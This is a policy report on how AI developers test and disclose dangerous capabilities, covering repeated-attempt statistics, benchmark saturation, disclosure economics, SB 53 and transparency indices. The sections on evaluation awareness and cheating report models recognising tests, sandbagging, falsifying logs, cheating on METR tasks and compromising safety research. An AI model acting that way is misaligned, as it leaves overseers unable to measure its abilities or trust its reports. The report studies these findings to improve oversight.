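Let *p* be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

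*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

If a model fails a task in all 20 attempts of a test, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14%. Suppose the true rate is 10%. About one such test in eight would still record no successes (0.9^20 ≈ 12%). A developer could then truthfully report that the model failed every time, even though a user who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10).

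Testers can lower the upper bound on a model's success rate by running more attempts, but only slowly. They need about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%, and at a true rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A 10% success rate is more worrying in hacking than in biology. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked and can run many attempts in parallel for the price of the tokens. Someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks for each attempt and may not know why it failed.

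An average success rate can also hide differences between tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks on average with one attempt and 68.7% with four. If it had a 55.9% chance of solving every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. Sol could probably solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. So a reader can't treat one attempt at each of 20 different tasks as 20 attempts at the same task.

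To do the calculation properly, a reader needs the developer to state:

- how many times the model attempted each task, and how many of those attempts succeeded;
- whether each attempt started afresh, or the model could learn from earlier ones;
- what counted as success, and whether the testers excluded any runs;
- which version they tested, with which tools and safeguards;
- how much time and how many tokens each attempt had.

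The official then has to supply one more number, which no developer can know for certain: how many attempts a real attacker would make.

### When a test becomes too easy

Some tests stop being informative however often the testers run them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how this happens. In their formula, the power of a single test question to distinguish between leading models is

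*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, and falls when the question is much too easy or much too hard. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to that kind of question. At *z* = 1 the question is useless. As models improve, only the hardest questions remain useful, and few people can write new ones.

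ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn security flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On newer items from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%. The newer items may be harder, or the models may have learned something about the older ones in training, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone. Either way, an official who saw only the 100% would overestimate Astra, and couldn't use the same test to tell whether the next model was more dangerous.

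A test that has become too easy is especially unhelpful for showing what a model can't do. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026), an experienced outside evaluator, ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

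Publishing every question would make a report easier to check, but it would also speed up the leaks. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret and making the procedures public, under independent supervision. An official can therefore accept secret questions, but should ask whether anyone independent has seen them. That is often hard to find out at present. The Simula researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's June card, because those results depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Similar practices were common at other developers.

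### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Models can often tell that they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples. This awareness most undermines tests of how a model chooses to behave. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models acted differently because they recognised they were being evaluated.

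Researchers check a model's written reasoning for signs that the model knows it is being tested. In one set of case studies, Anthropic chose mainly runs in which the model had not mentioned being tested, and warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Among the limitations in its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that they have stronger hidden abilities.

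A model that recognises a test gets too low a hacking score only if it also holds back. Apollo Research's list of deceptive behaviour by GPT-5 includes this possibility, in which the model underperforms in an evaluation to avoid losing abilities that would help it reach a long-term goal. GPT-5's deception rate depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. In an evaluation called Log Falsification, it was 3.4% when the instructions stated a goal weakly and 21% when they stated it strongly.

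A model might also hold back because it objects to the task, and testers have to request objectionable things to measure dangerous abilities. If a model quietly does a poor job of designing a pathogen, testers may record that it lacks the skill. An open refusal would be much less misleading, because testers would know they had not measured the skill.

Apollo Research's findings concern one model from 2025, so they do not show that developers' published scores are generally too low. But when a developer reports a low score, it should also report whether it varied the task description, tested a version trained to comply with every request, or used extra training to see whether the score would rise.

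The tests may be worse if developers use their models to build or grade them, because a model that does poor safety research could produce a poor test. According to Simula, UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included that result in its June card, though Simula's researchers thought the card gave it little prominence under a reassuring headline.

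Cheating can also make scores meaningless. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, the model cheated so often that the results depended on how METR counted the cheating. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported that METR did not regard any of its figures as a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. A less careful evaluator might have picked one figure and published it.

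### Standards for reporting evaluations

Researchers have written down what a good report of an evaluation should contain. The most relevant standard for the claim about Mythos 5.2 is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, and it comes with a three-page template for developers to fill in. STREAM asks them to report on:

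- **the threat:** which ability the test measures, which harm it relates to, what result would count as worrying or reassuring, and an example question;
- **the test:** how many questions there were, how the testers wrote and scored them, and how far the graders agreed;
- **elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to get its best performance;
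- **the results:** average and best scores, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty;
- **the comparison:** who the human participants were and how they did the test, or why there were none;
- **the interpretation:** how the results led to the company's conclusion, and what would have changed it.

A developer that followed this list would have to answer Mowshowitz's question about which score would have triggered CB-2, and would supply most of what a reader needs for the calculation about repeated attempts. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends publishing a standard error with every score, and a larger one when questions come in related groups, because ten questions about the same document provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

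STREAM has two limits that matter for Mythos 5.2. First, its initial version concentrates on benchmarks, while Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depended mainly on teams of people and the experts who graded them. Second, a developer can fully describe a test that is weak. If participants had 16 hours and poor tools, readers would learn that from the report, but they still wouldn't know what a better-equipped team could do in six months.

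Developers that follow the EU code already report much of the same information, but only to the AI Office. No American state requires developers to follow STREAM. But if a large developer promised in its California safety framework to report its biological evaluations according to STREAM, the state's Attorney General could sue it for leaving out the number of attempts.

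## Why would a developer report bad news about its own model?

A developer that follows STREAM will describe a bad test result properly, but it must first be willing to publish the result. Bad results can put off customers, attract regulators and commit the company to expensive safeguards. Economists have long studied the similar problem of sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. Two papers from 1981 predict that, under ideal conditions, nearly every seller will voluntarily tell the truth. AI developers don't work under those conditions, and the differences help explain where the American laws are weak.

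### Why silence can look worse than bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. For the same reason, a seller who says nothing probably has an empty box.

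Suppose four developers have tested their models for safety, and the models scored 80, 60, 40 and 20, where a higher score means a safer model. Customers know that all four developers have results, but don't know the scores.

1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model scores the average, 50. The developers with 80 and 60 therefore gain by publishing.
2. Customers now assume that the two silent developers average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too.
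3. Only the developer with 20 remains silent, and customers can work out its score anyway.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, where an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses what to show a decision-maker, such as its regulator. The regulator should be extremely sceptical about anything the firm leaves out, and the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

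Grossman concluded that if truthful disclosure costs nothing, governments need to ban lying but not to require disclosure. A broad duty to disclose might do harm, because sellers who feared lawsuits would bury the important facts among irrelevant ones. But he told readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution", since the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. He also thought disclosure laws might help when a product can have so many defects that buyers don't know what to ask about, as with a house. Officials reading about a new AI model are in much the same position.

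Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. To correct fully for this selection, the buyer has to know how many facts the seller chose from. Suppose a model's scores on different safety tests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the developer reports the best three. If it ran five tests, those three will average about 0.67. If it ran fifty, they will average about 0.96, although the model is no safer. An official who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't tell whether high scores reflect a safe model or selective reporting.

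### How untested models provide cover

Unravelling also depends on everyone knowing that the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts whose disclosure wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager knows anything. A manager with no information can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea.

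Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a share *q* of developers have never run the test. Each developer wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible. A developer with a result will publish it only if the score is above *t*, the score readers assume for developers that publish nothing.

The silent group then contains two kinds of developer. Those that never tested make up a share *q* of all developers, and their models would average ½. Those hiding a score below *t* make up a share (1 − *q*)*t*, and their scores average *t*/2. Readers can't separate the two, so they give every silent developer the average of the whole group. A developer that scored exactly *t* gains nothing either way, so this average must equal *t*:

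(*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*)*t* × *t*/2) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*) = *t*

The general form of this condition appears in Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides for a Stanford course. For evenly spread scores, the solution is

*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If a quarter of developers have never tested, *t* is 1/3. Out of 120 developers, 60 publish and 60 stay silent, 30 because they have no result and 30 because their result is below 1/3. Readers treat a silent developer that scored 0.1 as if it had scored 1/3. Honest developers that never tested lose out, because readers assume their models are worse than they probably are.

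A few untested models can let a larger number of developers hide bad results. If only one developer in 100 has never tested its model, *t*, the threshold below which developers withhold their results, falls to 1/11, but ten of the 100 still stay silent, and nine of those ten are hiding a bad result.

Outside evidence can lead a developer to release some of the poor results it has withheld. Jung and Kwon suggest that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may release information they had withheld, to show that things aren't as bad as people fear. Similarly, if a third-party evaluator published an alarming finding about a model, its developer might publish a mediocre result of its own.

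### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

Outsiders can reasonably assume that the largest companies test their flagship models for hacking and biological risks before release. A system card with no section on hacking would look suspicious, much as Grossman and Milgrom predict. Unreleased models fit Dye's theory better, because outsiders may not know that a model exists, let alone which tests it has been through. Smith suggests applying that theory to drug development, where trial results arrive at times investors can't predict.

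When a firm clearly has the information, Smith finds the harm from disclosure a more likely reason for silence. If publishing harms a developer as much as losing *c* points of safety score, and scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, every developer scoring below 2*c* stays silent even if everyone knows it has tested. When *c* is 0.1, that is the bottom fifth. For AI developers, publishing could give away trade secrets or describe a dangerous ability in too much detail.

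Safety claims are also much harder to check than a count of apples. Officials with access to a model can rerun a hacking test, but nobody can confirm by inspecting a model that it is unable to help make a weapon. Grossman's answer for claims like this is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should suspect a carmaker that refuses. A developer could promise to pay for any harm its model causes, but the promise would be worth little if the damage exceeded the company's assets or if investigators couldn't trace a weapon back to the model. SB 53 penalises developers for breaching its duties but doesn't make them pay for catastrophes.

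The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. A high hacking score alarms officials, but it may attract customers who want a model that is very good at coding. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can also provoke someone to harm the firm, and the firm may disclose only middling results. An AI developer might likewise publish a score that impresses customers but hide one high enough to make a regulator step in. Developers don't always do this, however. OpenAI did the opposite when it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating.

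Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that staying silent hurts the developer. In Grossman's model, buyers pay less for an unlabelled box. A company choosing a programming assistant has little reason to pay less because the developer left a virology test out of its report, since the people a virus would harm are mostly not the developer's customers. Californian officials do care about such omissions, but SB 53 doesn't let them delay a release. The market therefore puts less pressure on AI developers than the theory suggests, which strengthens the case for a legal duty to disclose.

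### A duty to report tests and a duty to run them

SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under this wording, a developer that has done no assessment has nothing to summarise. A law could instead require every developer to run a specified test and report the result.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if it has to report only when it has done one and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

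Extending the example with 120 developers shows how this happens. While publication is optional, a developer that tests can hide a bad score and publish a good one. A third of those that test hide their results, and readers treat them as scoring 0.33. The rest publish scores that average 0.67. Before seeing its result, a developer that tests can therefore expect readers to give it about 0.56, against 0.33 if it doesn't test.

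Suppose a law then requires every developer to publish any test result it has. Readers now know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they assume 0.5, the average for an untested model. A developer that tests also expects 0.5 on average, so it no longer gains by testing.

| Rule | Expected score if the developer tests | Score readers assume if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Publication is optional | 0.56 | 0.33 |
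| Developers must publish any result they have | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Developers must run the test and publish the result | 0.50 | Not allowed |

Under the second rule, even a small cost makes testing unattractive, as does the risk of finding something that calls for expensive safeguards. The third rule makes testing compulsory. In this model, that might achieve a lot even without compulsory publication, because a developer with bad results could no longer pass as one that hadn't tested. Officials would still need to know that each developer had run the test properly.

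Real developers have other reasons to test. They need to know what they are selling, and they can't design good safeguards against abilities they haven't measured. In the model in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), a firm would like to commit to gathering no evidence, but it secretly gathers evidence anyway when doing so is cheap enough. Most tests are cheap for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

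Large developers are therefore unlikely to stop testing altogether. They are more likely to test too little. If a model fails to break into a network in 20 attempts, the team can stop and truthfully report no successes, or pay for another 280 attempts and risk finding one. A duty to summarise whatever the team did gives it no reason to continue. The EU comes closer to specifying what testing developers must do, because the AI Act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk and the code sets standards for how hard testers should try.

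Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for looking hard and finding a problem. Regular reporting dates might also help. METR and other evaluation organisations have argued that tying reports to a launch encourages companies to rush their assessments.

### Can a safety framework close the gap?

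A defender of SB 53 could argue that it requires specific tests, because each large developer specifies them in its own safety framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial before every major release to see whether its model helps beginners grow a virus. If it skips the trial, the Attorney General can sue it for breaking its framework, so it can't avoid bad news simply by not testing.

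But the company can change the promise without any agency's approval. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On a plain reading, it could drop the trial on 1 June, release the model on 10 June and publish the new framework on 1 July. Officials would then learn, three weeks after the model's release, that the company had dropped the trial.

Rewriting still carries some risk. The company has to justify the change publicly, rivals and journalists can compare the two versions, and the company cannot legally make a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it dropped a test because an early run had gone badly but called the test outdated, the state could sue, though it would have to prove the real motive, probably from internal messages.

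SB 53 penalises companies for breaking the promises in their frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to run "appropriate evaluations" than a promise to run a trial with 50 beginners. Frameworks are most useful to officials when they commit a company to a specific test, and a specific amount of effort, before it knows the result.

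### How much do the fines matter?

For a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine equals about 18 hours of revenue. For larger companies, the same maximum is an even smaller share of revenue. The table shows the maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of 10 billion, in dollars for the American laws and euros for the EU.

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in sales |
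|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 53 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million per violation | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| EU AI Act | €300 million (3% of turnover) | 11 days |

A company deciding whether to hide a bad result will consider its chances of getting caught. If it puts them at one in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000 per violation in California and €30 million in the EU. A California court might find several violations in one report, and the EU might fine the company less than the maximum. A $100,000 fine would hardly matter to a company that stood to lose a week's sales by delaying a launch. The EU figure is about a day's revenue, so it could also be too small to deter the company.

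Neither California nor the EU fines a developer merely for reporting bad news. California doesn't forbid developers from releasing a dangerous model, so a company can honestly report a worrying result without penalty if it also applies the safeguards its framework promises. An honest report may be riskier for a company in the EU, where the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

Liability for false statements makes the claims in a report more trustworthy, and a developer that presents its three best results as typical may be held liable. But liability can also discourage disclosure. The Attorney General could challenge any claim a company volunteers, while omitting a test the law doesn't require it to mention creates no such risk, so a short report may be the safest legally.

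Economic theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Dye found that tougher legal sanctions can reduce voluntary disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) finds that they can increase it when managers receive news at random times between compulsory reports. AI developers are in a similar situation when they discover something between launches. But the paper's model concerns investors who sue over share prices, so raising California's cap wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

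### Reputation and rivals

Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news. Smith notes that this is common in ordinary financial markets, and cites a 2020 study in which Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found that the standard models can't explain how often managers forecast disappointing results. Managers may want a reputation for frankness, or worry that investors will sue them for speaking up too late.

An AI developer should benefit from a reputation for frankness, because it releases new models every few months and the same officials and evaluators read each report. Readers have more reason to believe a developer's report that a model is below a threshold if the developer has previously reported models above one. But Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A long, honest system card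 also gives critics much more to quote than a half-page report does.

Competition can also both encourage and discourage disclosure. A developer with a safer model wants customers to know it, and rivals can test each other's public models and complain about missing reports, as researchers did over Grok 4. But a report of a sudden jump in ability may show competitors which research is worth copying. Smith explains that firms tend to stay silent when their own good news would also encourage rivals to expand. The problem is smaller if every rival has to disclose the same things, because no company then has to be the only frank one. This is one of the better arguments for a common legal duty.

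### Staff who know what the tests found

Fines and reputation have little effect if nobody discovers what a company has hidden. The people most likely to know are its own staff and contractors. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) study rules on disclosing training data and find that outsiders can hardly check such disclosures by examining the finished model. They suggest that verification may have to start with people who know a report is wrong, such as data workers and vendors. Someone who graded a model's biology test might similarly know that a report misstates the result.

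California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that legislators narrowed the definition between 2 and 5 September 2025, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that protecting too many people could lead some to use the law unfairly against companies, and that companies also worried about their trade secrets.

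*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists contractors, consultants and external auditors among those SB 53 leaves unprotected. A virologist whom a developer hires for a month to grade its model's answers would probably get no protection, even if the system card misreported the grades.

SB 53 protects qualifying employees even before anyone is hurt, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press wrongly describes the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. The standard is still demanding, because SB 53 sets a high threshold of casualties or damage for a catastrophic risk. Luskin contrasts SB 53 with the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law that sets no such threshold and requires only that employees report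 in good faith.

Employees whom SB 53 doesn't protect can still report breaches of it under California's general whistleblower law. If an engineer outside the safety team learns that a system card contains a false claim about catastrophic risk, the general law should protect the engineer for reporting it to the Attorney General, because the claim breaks SB 53. But if the engineer discovers a dangerous ability that the company never tested for and never promised to test for, there may be no breach to report. SB 53 would protect a member of the safety team who reported the ability, but not the engineer.

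For those it covers, SB 53 has some useful provisions:

- A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from making a protected report.
- A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports with its directors every quarter, except with any director or officer whom a report accuses.
- If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.
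- Courts can order a developer to stop retaliating while a case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

Luskin objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or damages, which could matter to someone with a lot to lose. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement that effectively barred them from criticising it. SB 53 doesn't mention companies taking back equity. It bans contracts that block protected reports, but it doesn't give employees a right to criticise the company in public. A federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report in good faith, even if what they report doesn't threaten a catastrophe.

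David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

Few people can know more than Robinson about how OpenAI turns test results into published reports, so officials have good reason to take the criticism seriously. But the complaint is about culture and doesn't identify a false score or a missing test. A general assurance about controls doesn't show that the reports are sound, either. California's Attorney General would need specifics to act on the complaint. SB 53 might not protect an employee in Robinson's former job who supplied them, because a person who writes up risk assessments may not count as "responsible for" assessing the risk.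 The law also doesn't protect anyone for taking the details to a newspaper.

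## How complete and accurate have the published reports been?

Researchers outside the companies can't watch how a developer turns test results into a published report, as Robinson could at OpenAI, so they have to judge the reports by reading them. If a developer writes that it tested a model for hacking ability and found no serious risk, anyone can confirm that the report covers hacking. But a researcher would need the developer's records, or would have to repeat the tests, to confirm that the statement is true. Even if it is true, an official learns very little from it when the developer leaves out which tests it ran.

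Four projects have examined documents from many companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies disclose about their models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to score public documents. The Future of Life Institute had experts grade companies' safety practices for the latest edition of its AI Safety Index (July 2026). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks.

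| Project | Sample | Is the item in the document? | Is it true? | Is it informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index | 13 companies | Scored on 100 indicators | Not tested | Partly: some indicators require specifics, such as code and prompts |
| Transparency Atlas | 50 models | Scored by three language models | Not tested | Partly: the scorers separate detailed statements from superficial ones |
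| AI Safety Index | 9 companies | Mixed with judgements of conduct | Assumed | Left to the reviewers |
| Silent Revision | 12 pairs of framework versions | Scored for each change to a commitment | Tested only for developers' accounts of their revisions | Partly: Zhu separates specific accounts from general ones |

### A lower score on a harder test

Wan and colleagues defined 100 indicators, each a question about what a company discloses, and applied them to companies' flagship models as of May 2025. They asked 23 companies to submit reports. Only seven agreed, half as many as the year before, so the researchers compiled reports on six more from public material. Two people independently scored every item and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, and doing so raised the average by almost ten points.

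The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Changes to the test may explain part of the fall in 2025. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Information that companies published specially for the index had also raised the 2024 average. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

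Most of the indicators concern matters such as training data, energy use and terms of service. Only nine deal directly with a model's capabilities and risks, and the results on those are more useful to an official:

- Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.
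- Two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. Only IBM did so for its risk tests.
- None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much a high score owes to leaked answers.

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the first result. A good capability score helps sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue the company.

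A company's documents can earn a high total and still be of little help to an official who is worried about catastrophic risk. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the history of the index, for its Granite models. It put the cost of one of them at about $10 million, so that model is very unlikely to have come near California's computing threshold. OpenAI scored 35 for o3, the model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists on an exam. An official would probably learn more about dangerous abilities from OpenAI's documents than from IBM's, even though OpenAI's are much less complete.

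### One company, two very different scores

The Atlas works without the companies' help. For each topic, such as cyber risk, software searches the web for a developer's documents, and three language models decide by majority vote whether the documents cover the topic in detail, merely mention it or omit it. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the total score, and scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

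Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI a score of about 80%, among the best results, but Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that xAI shared no information about its models' risks.

Both scores could be fair. Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for Grok 4.1, a later model for which xAI had published material on refusals and dangerous uses. The Atlas also gives much less weight to training data and computing, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing. But an official who saw only one of the scores would get a badly incomplete picture of xAI.

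The Atlas's automatic scoring is another reason for caution, because it relies on language models to judge what is relevant. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on a similar job, it found relevant information that their own team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and it took experts to tell the difference. The Atlas paper also describes 23 subsections but assigns weights to 36, without explanation.

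Its findings about gaps are more plausible than its rankings, because language models can probably recognise a missing topic more reliably than they can judge whether a paragraph is useful. Across the 50 models, documents lost 148 of a possible 200 points for missing or thin coverage of deceptive behaviour.

### What expert graders could see

For the AI Safety Index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered a survey. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

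These grades measure much more than reporting. Even the grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One of the seven reviewers leads Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53.

The reviewers' comments are more useful here than the grades. The reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials are controlled experiments that test whether a model makes people more able to cause harm, so they are directly relevant to the fear that amateurs could use AI to make weapons. The reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

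OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use. It told the institute that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The timing is more informative than a long list of evaluators' names.

The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. A company that ran a careful trial and kept it secret could get the same grade as one that ran no trial.

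### Changes that developers don't mention

Zhu's study comes closest to testing accuracy, because when a developer describes how it revised its safety framework, anyone can compare that description with the old and new versions, which are both public.

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

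Developers had published such an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly announced 140 of these and left out 118. For the other 134 they gave only a general indication, such as a line about less prescriptive safeguards that didn't identify the commitments affected. Zhu calls the share that readers couldn't properly identify the silent revision rate:

(118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

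If the general indications count as disclosure, the rate falls to 30%.

Some of the omissions matter directly to governments. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in its 12-item changelog. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had removed the example of a twofold acceleration from its AI research threshold, leaving the threshold without a number.

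Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. By the stricter measure, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't conclude that companies were hiding the weakenings, since the staff who write a changelog may be keener to describe what they have added.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution, partly because Zhu designed the coding rules and was the only human coder. Claude, made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding, and the independent checks also used Claude models. Agreement was close on which changes were material but weaker on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. The result also depends on the unit of counting, as the strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments.

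Publishing a marked-up copy of the old text largely solves the problem of unreported changes, because readers can see every edit. Anthropic did this for five of the seven revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, version 3.0. It made 86 material changes, 27 of which Anthropic's account didn't mention even in general terms. The AI Safety Index reviewers also criticised this revision for retreating from a promise to pause development.

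None of this establishes whether companies keep the commitments that remain. That question led to the first dispute under SB 53.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations, so the company couldn't rule it out and applied the classification as a precaution.

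A High rating triggers several protections under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The clause at issue covers safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model with this rating internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that tracks the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, along with OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

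OpenAI's defence rests on a note in the system card. The company wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding.

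OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety policy, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to sabotage a company from within. But much of the evidence against the defence comes from the same system card, in which OpenAI admitted that "we do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that such monitoring would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment. It also reported that testers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. The testers may have been guiding the model, so this doesn't prove long-range autonomy, but it makes a confident denial of it harder to accept.

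OpenAI also treated hacking and autonomy differently. It assumed its model had the hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it took a lack of evidence of autonomy to mean that the model lacked that ability, even though it had no good test for it.

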